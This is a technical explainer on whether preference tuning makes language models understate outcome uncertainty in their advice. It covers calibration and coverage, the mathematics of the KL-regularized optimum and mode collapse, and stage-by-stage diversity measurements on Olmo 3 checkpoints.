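# Do preference-tuned language models understate the spread of outcomes when they give advice?

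## What it means to understate the spread of outcomes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on these models, and people ask them whether to change jobs, buy a house or open a business. Good advice on such a choice has to convey both the most likely result and the outcome spread, meaning how widely the possible results differ, weighted by their probabilities.

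Developers usually train chatbots partly on judgments of which of two answers is better. This training tends to make a model's outputs less varied. The model may also make the future look more certain than it is, but the loss of variety alone does not show that it does.

### From base model to assistant

Training starts with pretraining on a very large body of text, where the network scores better the more probability it gives to the text that actually comes next. If a sentence continues one way in 70% of documents and another way in 30%, the network does best by assigning probabilities of 70% and 30%, so it learns proportions as well as facts. The resulting base model is not yet much use as an adviser. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and continues with further questions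 about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the question-and-answer format. The developer collects prompts with good replies and trains the model to imitate the replies, using the same next-token objective as before. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The smaller of the family's two reasoning models was trained on about 2.3 million such examples.

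Preference tuning uses comparisons between pairs of answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into three parts. In feedback collection, people compare answers. In reward modelling, a separate network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score answers. In policy optimization, reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same mathematical objective but adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves, without a reward model.

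Preference tuning does not require human preferences. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took each preferred answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and each rejected answer from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. Explanations of lost variety that rely on the tastes of human raters do not easily apply to pairs like these.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses a program instead of a judge to evaluate outputs. The program checks whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or whether code runs correctly, and training makes successful outputs more likely.

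All of this together is called post-training, and developers rarely keep its parts separate. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, went through SFT and then RLHF. DeepSeek R1, a later reasoning model, went through reinforcement learning on checkable problems, another round of SFT, and a final stage that mixed checkable rewards with learned preference rewards. In some of the 2026 recipes Lambert describes, developers train several specialist models and then distil them into one. Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot therefore measures the effect of all the post-training, and preference tuning is only part of it.

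### A café's first year

Suppose that someone is thinking of opening a café, and that the probabilities of its first-year result are as follows.

| Result | Probability | Distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of $60,000 | 10% | −$71,000 |
| Loss of $10,000 | 40% | −$21,000 |
| Gain of $30,000 | 40% | +$19,000 |
| Gain of $90,000 | 10% | +$79,000 |

The mean is the sum of the results, each multiplied by its probability. In thousands of dollars, that is 0.1 × (−60) + 0.4 × (−10) + 0.4 × 30 + 0.1 × 90 = 11, or a gain of $11,000. The variance, a common measure of spread, is the average squared distance from the mean, which here is 0.1 × 71² + 0.4 × 21² + 0.4 × 19² + 0.1 × 79² = 1,449. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures the typical distance from the mean and is about $38,000, more than three times the mean.

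Suppose an adviser tells the owner that the result will lie between −$15,000 and $35,000 with 95% probability. That range contains the two middle results, which have a combined probability of 80%, so one café in five would fall outside it, rather than the one in twenty that the adviser's figure implies. Widening the range to include one of the extreme results raises the probability only to 90%. A range that contains the result at least 95% of the time therefore has to run from −$60,000 to $90,000, which is three times as wide.

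The two results that the adviser left out account for a fifth of the probability but 78% of the variance. If the adviser ignored them and treated the middle results as equally likely, the mean would be $10,000, only $1,000 off, but the standard deviation would be $20,000, about half its true value. Someone who checked only the adviser's best guess would find almost nothing wrong with it, but an owner with $40,000 in savings would not have heard about the one result that could bankrupt the business.

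### Four things that studies measure

Research on narrowness in language models draws on at least four different quantities, and the café helps to keep them apart.

Sampling spread is how much a model's answers differ when it is asked the same question many times. Models usually choose their tokens at random, according to the probabilities they compute, so repeated runs can produce different replies. If a hundred runs of "What will my café make in its first year?" produce "a gain of $30,000" ninety-seven times, the sampling spread is narrow. A model could instead produce the four results in proportions of 10, 40, 40 and 10. Across a hundred owners, those answers would match the actual results better, but each owner would still see only one figure and not learn that the others were possible. A model that gave every owner the complete table would give excellent advice with no sampling spread.

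A stated probability is the model's estimate of how likely an event is. This café has a 50% chance of losing money, so a reply of 25% makes the venture look safer than it is. A stated range, such as the adviser's −$15,000 to $35,000, is an interval for an unknown quantity, given with the probability that the interval contains it.

The remaining quantity is the set of options or scenarios that a reply mentions. A reply might describe a slow start and a steady trade but leave out the $60,000 loss. It might also recommend the café without mentioning a market stall. Leaving out the stall narrows the owner's choices but doesn't misstate how the café could turn out. Lists of scenarios are also limited as evidence because they often don't include probabilities. A warning that the business "could fail" is consistent with a one in ten chance of failure and with a one in a thousand chance.

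Experiments have found that a model can be too narrow on one of these quantities and accurate on another. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested a model on five tasks with known target distributions. The results were scored by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It ranges from 0, when the two sets are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. (An adviser whose only answer is "a gain of $30,000" is at a distance of 0.6 from the café's table.) The model's answers were 0.52 from the target when it had to produce one sample per request, and 0.03 when it had to write out the probabilities.

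In *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests that compare models' answers with those of human populations, most general-purpose models came closer to the human distribution when they described it than when researchers sampled their answers repeatedly. But Centaur-70B, one of several models built to predict behaviour, ranked second when sampled and last when describing the distribution. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) calls the discrepancy between the two methods the "knowledge-to-simulation gap".

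Advice should be judged by the text of the reply, since that is all the user sees. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) likewise argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that token probabilities, confidence expressed in words, and behaviour such as hedging can each be reliable while the others are not, and that chatbot users depend on the words and the hedging. Evidence of narrow sampling is therefore a reason to check the stated probabilities and ranges, but it cannot replace that check.

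### Chance in the world and missing knowledge

Some of the uncertainty about how a café will do comes from chance. Even someone who knew everything knowable in advance couldn't be sure of the result, because it depends on the weather, when a rival opens and whether the cook stays healthy. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and no further information removes it. Other uncertainty comes from not knowing something that is already fixed. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more information would reduce it.

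Studies of overconfidence often test only whether a model's stated uncertainty accounts for missing knowledge. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) gave models Fermi-style questions, which call for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up. Each quantity had one true value, and the models' 99% ranges contained it 65% of the time on average. This is a severe failure, but the same model might still describe the odds of a well-understood gamble correctly.

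Advice usually involves both kinds, and they add up. The café's table is itself an estimate, because nobody has counted the passers-by. Suppose every figure in it is equally likely to be $40,000 too high or too low. The mean stays at $11,000, but the variance rises from 1,449 to 3,049, and the standard deviation from about $38,000 to about $55,000. An adviser who reported the table accurately but treated it as certain would still understate the spread the owner faces.

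### Calibration, coverage and overconfidence

A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities they give match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, so one café failing doesn't show that a 50% estimate of its chance of failure was wrong. Calibration also has limited value on its own, because a forecaster who gave every new café the average failure rate for the trade would be calibrated but would tell an owner nothing about their café in particular.

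For ranges, the matching idea is coverage, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the stated range. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, write it as

Coverage = (1/N) × Σ 1(lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ),

where N is the number of questions, lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper ends of the range for question i, yᵢ is the true value, and the term after the sum sign equals 1 when the value lies inside the range and 0 when it does not. Ranges at the 90% level should have coverage of about 90%. A range from minus infinity to infinity would always succeed, so studies normally add a score that penalizes width.

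Overconfidence means stating probabilities that are too high, or giving ranges that contain the truth less often than they should. Qin and Andriushchenko tested 11 models on 1,000 numerical questions about events after the models' training data ended. The best model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose 90% ranges contained the true answer 79.1% of the time.

However, a range can miss the true result because it is too narrow or because it is in the wrong place, so low coverage doesn't always mean understated spread. A forecast that the café will gain between $100,000 and $250,000 is exactly as wide as the full range of true results but contains none of them. Qin and Andriushchenko found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fairly wide ranges that still missed a substantial share of the answers. To show understated spread, researchers need to look at width as well as coverage.

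### What would establish the claim

To show that preference tuning makes a model's advice understate the spread of outcomes, a study needs to compare the advice with the actual spread, which can be known in advance, as with a gamble at fixed odds, or observed later. The study also needs to compare the same model just before and just after preference tuning, with nothing else changed. In most training recipes, the "before" model should be the copy saved at the end of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not the base model.

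Researchers need actual outcomes to show that a tuned model's ranges are too narrow and not just narrower than before, since the earlier ranges may have been too wide. They also need to compare the model before and after preference tuning, or they can find overconfidence but cannot tell where it came from. For a decisive test, they might ask the SFT and preference-tuned versions of one model for 90% ranges on the first-year results of several hundred small businesses, then check those ranges against the accounts once the year is over. If the preference-tuned version gave narrower ranges, and they contained, say, 70% of the results compared with 88% for the SFT version, the claim would hold for that model and that sort of question.

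Most studies meet only one of the two requirements. Qin and Andriushchenko used questions with observed answers, but tested no base models or intermediate checkpoints. Many experiments on variety compare models before and after tuning, but they use requests such as writing a story, for which no true distribution exists.

An early study, *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023), came close to having both. It had the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 models continue real series of numbers, and the chat versions generally forecast worse. But they had been through all of post-training, not only preference tuning, and the scores didn't separate misplaced forecasts from overly narrow ones. Tuning also doesn't always make forecasts worse. In *Context is Key* (2024), another forecasting benchmark, instruction tuning made Llama 3 models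 about twice as bad under one method of forecasting but did no harm to Mixtral 8x7B.

Two more recent studies isolate preference tuning better, though neither tests ranges for the results of a choice. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested models that include base, SFT and DPO versions from a single Mistral lineage. It used questions with known answers, which test missing knowledge, not chance, and measured confidence by sampling many replies and taking the share that agreed in meaning. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared models with identical SFT, with and without preference tuning. It measured whether several models make the same errors, not how wide a range any one of them gives.

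Developers could supply much of the missing evidence, but they rarely publish it. OpenAI's GPT-4 report documented how RLHF affected calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine more recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Olmo 3. However, the Allen Institute has released Olmo 3's checkpoints from every stage, so anyone with the computing power can compare calibration between stages.

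## Why preference training favours one answer

When raters slightly prefer one answer, preference tuning can make a model give that answer almost every time. This can happen even when training works as intended, because the narrow distribution is the exact solution to the optimization problem that developers set. Deriving it takes only a few lines of algebra.

### From comparisons to scores

A rater who compares two answers says only which is better, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. Developers usually get one from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. It gives every answer y a score r(y), and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

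P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

If answers A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. If 60% of raters prefer A, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. An 80% majority corresponds to a gap of about 1.39. The probabilities depend only on these gaps, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change them. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

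The reward model can learn the same gap of 0.41 from quite different situations. Six people in ten may really prefer A, every rater may be nearly indifferent and pick A slightly more often, or A may be correct and four raters in ten missed the mistake in B.

### The best trade-off between reward and change

Reinforcement learning then looks for the answer probabilities π(y) that maximize

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

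The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, usually the copy saved after supervised fine-tuning. The divergence is zero when each answer has the same probability under both models. The number β sets how strongly training penalises the divergence.

Adding a tiny amount of probability to an answer y changes J at the rate r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − β. At the optimum this rate must be the same for every answer, because otherwise shifting probability from an answer with a low rate to one with a high rate would increase J. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

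π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tuned model therefore starts from each answer's reference probability and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same optimum.

Only the ratio of reward to β appears in the result, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the rewards.

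### Two answers and a 60% majority

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, combined this optimum with the Bradley–Terry model. If a share p of raters prefers A to B, the odds in the tuned model are

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β).

Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability and 60% of raters prefer A. With β = 1, the tuned model's odds of A over B are 1.5, so it gives A 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer A. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, so it gives A 98% of the time. The table shows how often it gives A for other majorities.

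| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Slocum and colleagues put the usual values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. At the lower end, a 51% preference for one answer is enough to make the model give it almost every time.

The reference model still affects the result. If it gave A only 10% of the time, a 60% majority for A at β = 0.1 would raise A to 87%, not 98%.

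Whether this is a fault depends on why the raters disagree. If the 40% who preferred B overlooked an error in it, a model that gives A 98% of the time is better than one that copies the raters' mistakes. In HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, raters disagree 37% of the time. Slocum and colleagues note that much of this may be random noise, in which case some exaggeration of the majority preference helps filter it out, as a majority vote would. But where both answers are good, or nobody can yet know which is right, the same exaggeration means the model rarely gives a reasonable alternative.

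### Where the pressure comes from

Researchers disagree about which part of preference training makes models favour one answer. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty. The KL divergence equals a cross-entropy term minus the tuned model's entropy. The cross-entropy is large when the tuned model gives answers that are unlikely under the reference model, and the entropy measures how evenly the tuned model spreads its probability. The ordinary objective weights both terms by β, so a developer who wants more variety has to increase β, which also ties the model more closely to the reference.

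Their alternative, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight, α. The two-answer odds become

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)]^(β/α) × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/α).

In the earlier example, the reference model gives A 10% of the time and 60% of raters prefer A. If β is raised to 1 in the ordinary objective, the tuned model gives A 14% of the time, because the reference model now outweighs the raters' preferences. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, Soft Preference Learning raises this to 55%, close to the 60% of raters who prefer A.

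Without the penalty, the optimum would put all the probability on the top-scoring answer. The penalty therefore preserves what variety there is, and calling it the cause of favouring one answer is a little misleading. The algebra supports a narrower criticism, that the entropy term is too weak at the usual settings and developers cannot strengthen it separately.

The experiments fit that reading. Slocum and colleagues trained versions of Mistral-7B with DPO and with Soft Preference Learning at several values of α, then sampled 16 replies to each of 500 prompts. At a given level of quality, Soft Preference Learning produced more varied replies than DPO with a higher sampling temperature, the usual way to make a model's word choices more random. It also did better on hard mathematics problems when the model had 128 attempts, though ordinary DPO remained best on easy and medium ones. On two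 multiple-choice tests, DPO made the probabilities of the answer letters less well calibrated than they had been after supervised fine-tuning, while a larger α made them better calibrated than they had been at that stage. However, users don't see these internal probabilities. Raising α too far also made the replies worse.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute the problem to the target as a whole. They show that following the gradient of J moves the model towards π*, so a better algorithm or more computing power only brings it closer to a distribution that is already narrow. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the higher-reward answer is more than 10⁴³ times as likely under π*. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence changes the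 formula but does not guarantee a broad distribution, although some researchers had expected it to preserve variety.

Their analysis also shows that answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference model, whatever the value of β. If one correct solution starts out fifteen times as likely as another, it is still fifteen times as likely at the optimum. When the answer with the higher reward is less likely under the reference model, β determines which answer is more likely after training. In one simulation, the answer with reward 0.75 was about seven times as likely under the reference model as the answer with reward 1. The formula predicts that the two become equally likely at β = 0.13, and the answer with reward 1 did overtake the other as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10.

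A third account concerns the path that training takes. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, drop the penalty and study a model that simply climbs towards higher average reward. They derive the rate at which the odds between two outcomes i and j change:

d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the current average reward. Each update is the advantage multiplied by the answer's current probability, so when two answers have equal rewards, the more common one gets the larger update. Suppose two good answers have a reward of 1 and probabilities of 50% and 30%, and a bad answer has a reward of 0 and a probability of 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.2. Their updates are 0.10 and 0.06, so the more common answer's lead grows even though it is no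 better.

Sinha and colleagues write that this does not depend on unequal rewards, but their equation requires at least one worse outcome, since every advantage is zero when all the rewards are the same. The pull between the two good answers also weakens as the bad one disappears. More importantly for preference tuning, the theorem omits the KL penalty, which gives the objective a stable optimum short of complete collapse, and DPO does not work by increasing an average reward. The explanation fits reinforcement learning on checkable tasks better, especially when the penalty is weak or absent.

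The proposed remedy is to divide each reward by the frequency of the outcome. On a grid with four equally good regions, a standard algorithm put most of its probability on one region, while the corrected version covered all four. The correction reduced the distance to the intended distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid, the reduction was much smaller, with the distance falling from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

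GX-Chen and colleagues give the most general explanation for preference tuning, and the one by Slocum and colleagues is best understood as a diagnosis of one adjustable part of it. Both explanations imply that collecting more comparisons won't solve the problem, because more data makes the estimate of p more accurate but doesn't change the exponent 1/β.

Supervised fine-tuning differs in this respect because its target is the distribution of the example answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small chat models on people's answers to three large surveys. Before this training, two independent answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did, for three of the four models. With enough examples, the ratio came close to 1 for all four. On programming tasks, some models started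 with more variety than people, and training reduced it towards the human level. Supervised fine-tuning can still narrow a model's answers if the developer's examples are all alike, but the narrowing then comes from the examples.

The proposed remedies also target different distributions. Soft Preference Learning with α = 1 follows the raters' shares, adjusted for the reference model. Sinha and colleagues make probability proportional to reward. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards of good but rare answers until all answers above a threshold are equally likely. None of these targets is the distribution of real-world outcomes. If each of the café's four possible results counted as a good answer, the last method would aim for 25% each, although the true probabilities are 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%.

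### Above zero but out of sight

A theorem in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict all this. The paper derives the same optimum and notes that exp(r(y)/β) is always positive, so if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the tuned model does too. It concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that the model cannot end up with only one possible answer.

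The theorem is correct, and its condition is easy to meet, since language models normally give every token a probability above zero. But a positive probability can be too small to matter. With a 60% majority and a penalty weight β of 0.01, the tuned model would give answer B about once in 4 × 10¹⁷ requests. No user would ever see it, and no practical experiment could distinguish its probability from zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* also states that the probabilities concentrate on the highest-scoring answers as the penalty weight approaches zero, and its experiments set that weight to 0.01. The theorem rules out complete collapse, but it doesn't rule out nearly all the probability ending up on one or a few answers, which is the concern about variety.

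### A taste for typical text

So far the rewards have been arbitrary numbers, but raters' preferences follow patterns, and some of them favour narrowness directly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters like familiar, predictable text for its own sake. They base the idea on research in psychology, which has found that people tend to judge easily processed statements as truer and better. Their model of the reward is

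r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is now the strength of the bias towards typical text (not the entropy weight of Soft Preference Learning). Substituting this into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β).

When answers are equally useful, the bias raises their reference probabilities to a power greater than 1, which favours whichever answer was already more common. Without the bias, they would keep their reference odds. Suppose the reference model gives two equally useful answers 60% and 40% of the time. An exponent of 2 moves the first to 69%, and an exponent of 10 moves it to 98%.

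Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and measured how typical each answer was by its likelihood under two large base models. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. When the typicality gap between an answer and its rival increased by one standard deviation, the answer's odds of getting the higher rating rose by 42% to 47%. From one standard deviation below the average gap to one above, its probability of getting the higher rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

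In four more preference datasets, five base models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

This is good evidence that preference data leans towards typical text, but weaker evidence about why. Answers with equal correctness ratings can still differ in clarity or completeness, and a clear answer may also be a typical one. The second test didn't match answers for correctness. One of its datasets, UltraFeedback, contains judgments by GPT-4, so the lean isn't limited to human raters. Neither test involved training a model. The estimates of α (0.57 and 0.65) also can't be converted directly into an exponent, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole answer.

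The account is also harder to apply to Olmo 3's preference pairs, where the preferred answer always came from the larger of two models. Those pairs would favour typical text only if the larger model's answers were more typical.

### A reward for sounding sure

Confident wording is more relevant to advice. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) describes an experiment in which reward models scored copies of the same answer with different confidence scores attached. The answers came from RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. The reward models consistently rated the copy with the higher confidence score more highly, whether the answer was the better or the worse one. A reward that encouraged calibration would favour low confidence on the worse answers.

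*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared plain statements with statements that contained "strengtheners", such as "I'm certain", or "weakeners", such as "I think it might be". A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and weakened ones −1.86. In human preference data, raters similarly marked down expressions of doubt but did not particularly favour expressions of certainty. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback used more strengtheners than weakeners, while base models and models with only instruction tuning did the opposite.

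Together, the two studies suggest that preference tuning discourages hedging, and that it encourages high confidence when a reply has to state a number. But both date from 2024, and developers may have corrected their reward models since.

### One reply can still give a wide range

In every formula above, y is a complete reply, which can describe many outcomes. Suppose a model has two possible replies for the café owner, one giving a wide range (−$60,000 to $90,000) and the other giving the narrow range that is right only 80% of the time (−$15,000 to $35,000). Both replies claim 95% confidence. The reference model gives them equally often, and β is 0.1.

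If 60% of raters prefer the wide reply, the tuned model gives it to 98% of owners, so nearly every owner hears about the possible $60,000 loss even though tuning has removed almost all variety from the model's replies. The same loss of variety occurs if 60% prefer the narrow reply, but then 98% of owners get a range that is too small. Restoring variety would not fully correct this, since Soft Preference Learning with α = 1 would still give the narrow reply to 60% of owners in the second case.

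The result therefore depends on which reply raters reward. They choose long before the café has any accounts, so they can judge whether a range sounds reasonable or useful, but not whether it will contain the café's actual figure. The findings on hedging make a preference for the narrow reply plausible but don't establish it, because "between −$60,000 and $90,000" contains no hedging words and both replies claim the same 95% confidence. A direct test would show raters, and the reward models trained on their choices, pairs of replies that differ only in the width of the range.

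## Where Olmo 3 loses variety during training

The algebra shows how preference tuning can narrow a model's answers, but not how much variety remains when that tuning begins. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, using the Allen Institute's released Olmo 3 checkpoints. On average, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removed more variety than direct preference optimization (DPO), and the size of each loss varied with the training data.

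### Thirteen checkpoints, sixteen answers

The 13 checkpoints have 7 billion parameters each, and all descend from one base model, which is itself among the 13. Models in the Think line write out their reasoning before they answer, and models in the Instruct line answer directly. Both lines go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Six RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

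Karouzos and colleagues gave the models 15 tasks, including summarizing, programming, mathematics, story writing and answering questions about contested values. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 16 times. For the Think models, the researchers compared only the final answers, not the reasoning.

Their main measure compares the meanings of the 16 answers. A separate network converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the average distance between the embeddings. It is 0 when the answers all mean the same thing and close to 1 when they are unrelated. The base model averaged 0.32, the final Think model 0.12 and the final Instruct model 0.11. A related measure uses the same similarities to calculate an effective number of different answers, which fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

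Outputs sometimes lost variety in meaning without losing variety in wording. On the story-writing task, Think's score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Embeddings are a rough guide to differences between forecasts. "The café will make $30,000" and "the café will lose $60,000" may have similar embeddings because they share a subject and most of their words. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that judges whether two answers agree or contradict each other. A score above 1 means that contradiction outweighs agreement. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and disputed topics, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, although their variety of meaning had fallen by 78%. The researchers could not tell whether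 the contradictions reflected different points of view or incoherence.

### Losses at each stage

The table gives the average change in the meaning score across the 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's score.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

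These percentages understate DPO's effect on the Think line, because little variety remained when DPO began. DPO removed 4 of the remaining 38 points in the Think line (about 11%) and 23 of the remaining 62 in the Instruct line (about 37%).

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In the Instruct line, DPO reduced variety mainly on tasks such as summarizing news, predicting the output of code and answering factual questions. On the open-ended tasks, which are closer to requests for advice, SFT accounted for most of the loss of variety in both lines.

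| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests from real users (WildBench) | −52% | −2% | −61% | −2% |
| Contested values (PRISM) | −75% | −3% | −65% | −11% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | −56% | −7% | −47% | −15% |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56% | −6% | −49% | −9% |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70% | −8% | −20% | −53% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −66% | −13% | −8% | −48% |

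Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lines to their training data. The Think line's SFT examples came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and SFT passes any lack of variety in its examples on to the model. The Instruct line's examples came from more sources, including several versions of GPT.

The best evidence for this explanation is that more supervised training made the answers more varied. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model rather than the base model, and Think's own SFT had already removed 62% of the variety. Training on the broader examples reduced the average loss of variety to 38%, which would be hard to explain if SFT always narrowed the answers.

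The evidence is still observational, because the two lines also used different DPO data and nobody trained otherwise identical models on examples from two teachers and from ten. No checkpoint went directly from the base model to DPO, so the results don't show what preference tuning would do to a model that still had all its variety. Both lines ended with about a third of the base model's variety, so broader SFT data may only delay the loss until DPO.

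RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety but improved much less than Instruct or Think. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the RL-Zero models answered 50% to 61% correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

Another possible cause was reasoning before answering. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by making the Think models skip their reasoning, and they report that variety did not recover on any task. Their scores support this for most tasks but not for summaries. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts to summarize, the final Think model's variety score doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also became worse. A judge model preferred them to reference summaries 12.5% of the time, down from 38%.

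### Fewer mistakes or fewer alternatives

When a model stops making mistakes, its answers become less varied, but no user would want the mistakes back. Karouzos and colleagues therefore calculated the meaning score twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once for all 16 answers and once for only the correct ones.

On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the base model scored 0.291 for variety across all its answers and 0.196 across its correct ones. The final Think model scored 0.089 and 0.064. Variety fell by 0.202 overall and by 0.132 among correct answers, so about 65% of the loss remained when incorrect answers were excluded. The same calculation gives 62% for Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues put the share at 38%, which does not match their scores. They may have reported the share of the loss that disappears when incorrect answers are excluded.

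On IFEval, which tests whether replies follow instructions about format, the paper attributes 83% of the lost variety to narrowing among correct answers, though its scores imply 91% to 95%. Either way, most of what the models lost was acceptable alternatives. On HumanEval, another set of programming problems, the share was below 10%, so most of the lost variety was among programs that didn't work.

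These shares are approximate because a problem counts towards the score for correct answers only if the model solved it at least twice. The base model solved few of the HumanEval problems, so its score for correct answers comes from the ones that were easiest for it.

Losing variety among correct answers can also be worthwhile if the answers get better. A judge model picked the stories of both final models over the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the stories' variety had fallen by 63%. Someone who wants one good story is better off. The loss of variety matters more on questions about values, where giving everyone the same answer leaves out reasonable views.

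Asking a model the same question repeatedly is also less useful when its answers vary little. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, doing the same made every model less accurate, including the base model. A user who gets the same reply from a chatbot many times has learned little about whether it is right.

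### Counting the next tokens

Other model families lose variety too, though not always at the same stage. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the loss token by token, using what they call the branching factor:

B = exp(H / N),

where H is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole answers and N is the number of tokens. B is the effective number of choices for the next token. A value of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Small differences build up quickly. Over ten tokens, a branching factor of 4 corresponds to about a million equally likely sequences and a branching factor of 2 to about a thousand.

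In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, post-training usually divided the branching factor by two to five. The reduction was largest at the start of a reply, where the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2. The reduction also depended on the task and the sampling settings. On science exam questions, with a lower sampling temperature, the branching factor of Llama 3 70B was 1.31 for the base version and 1.28 for the chat version.

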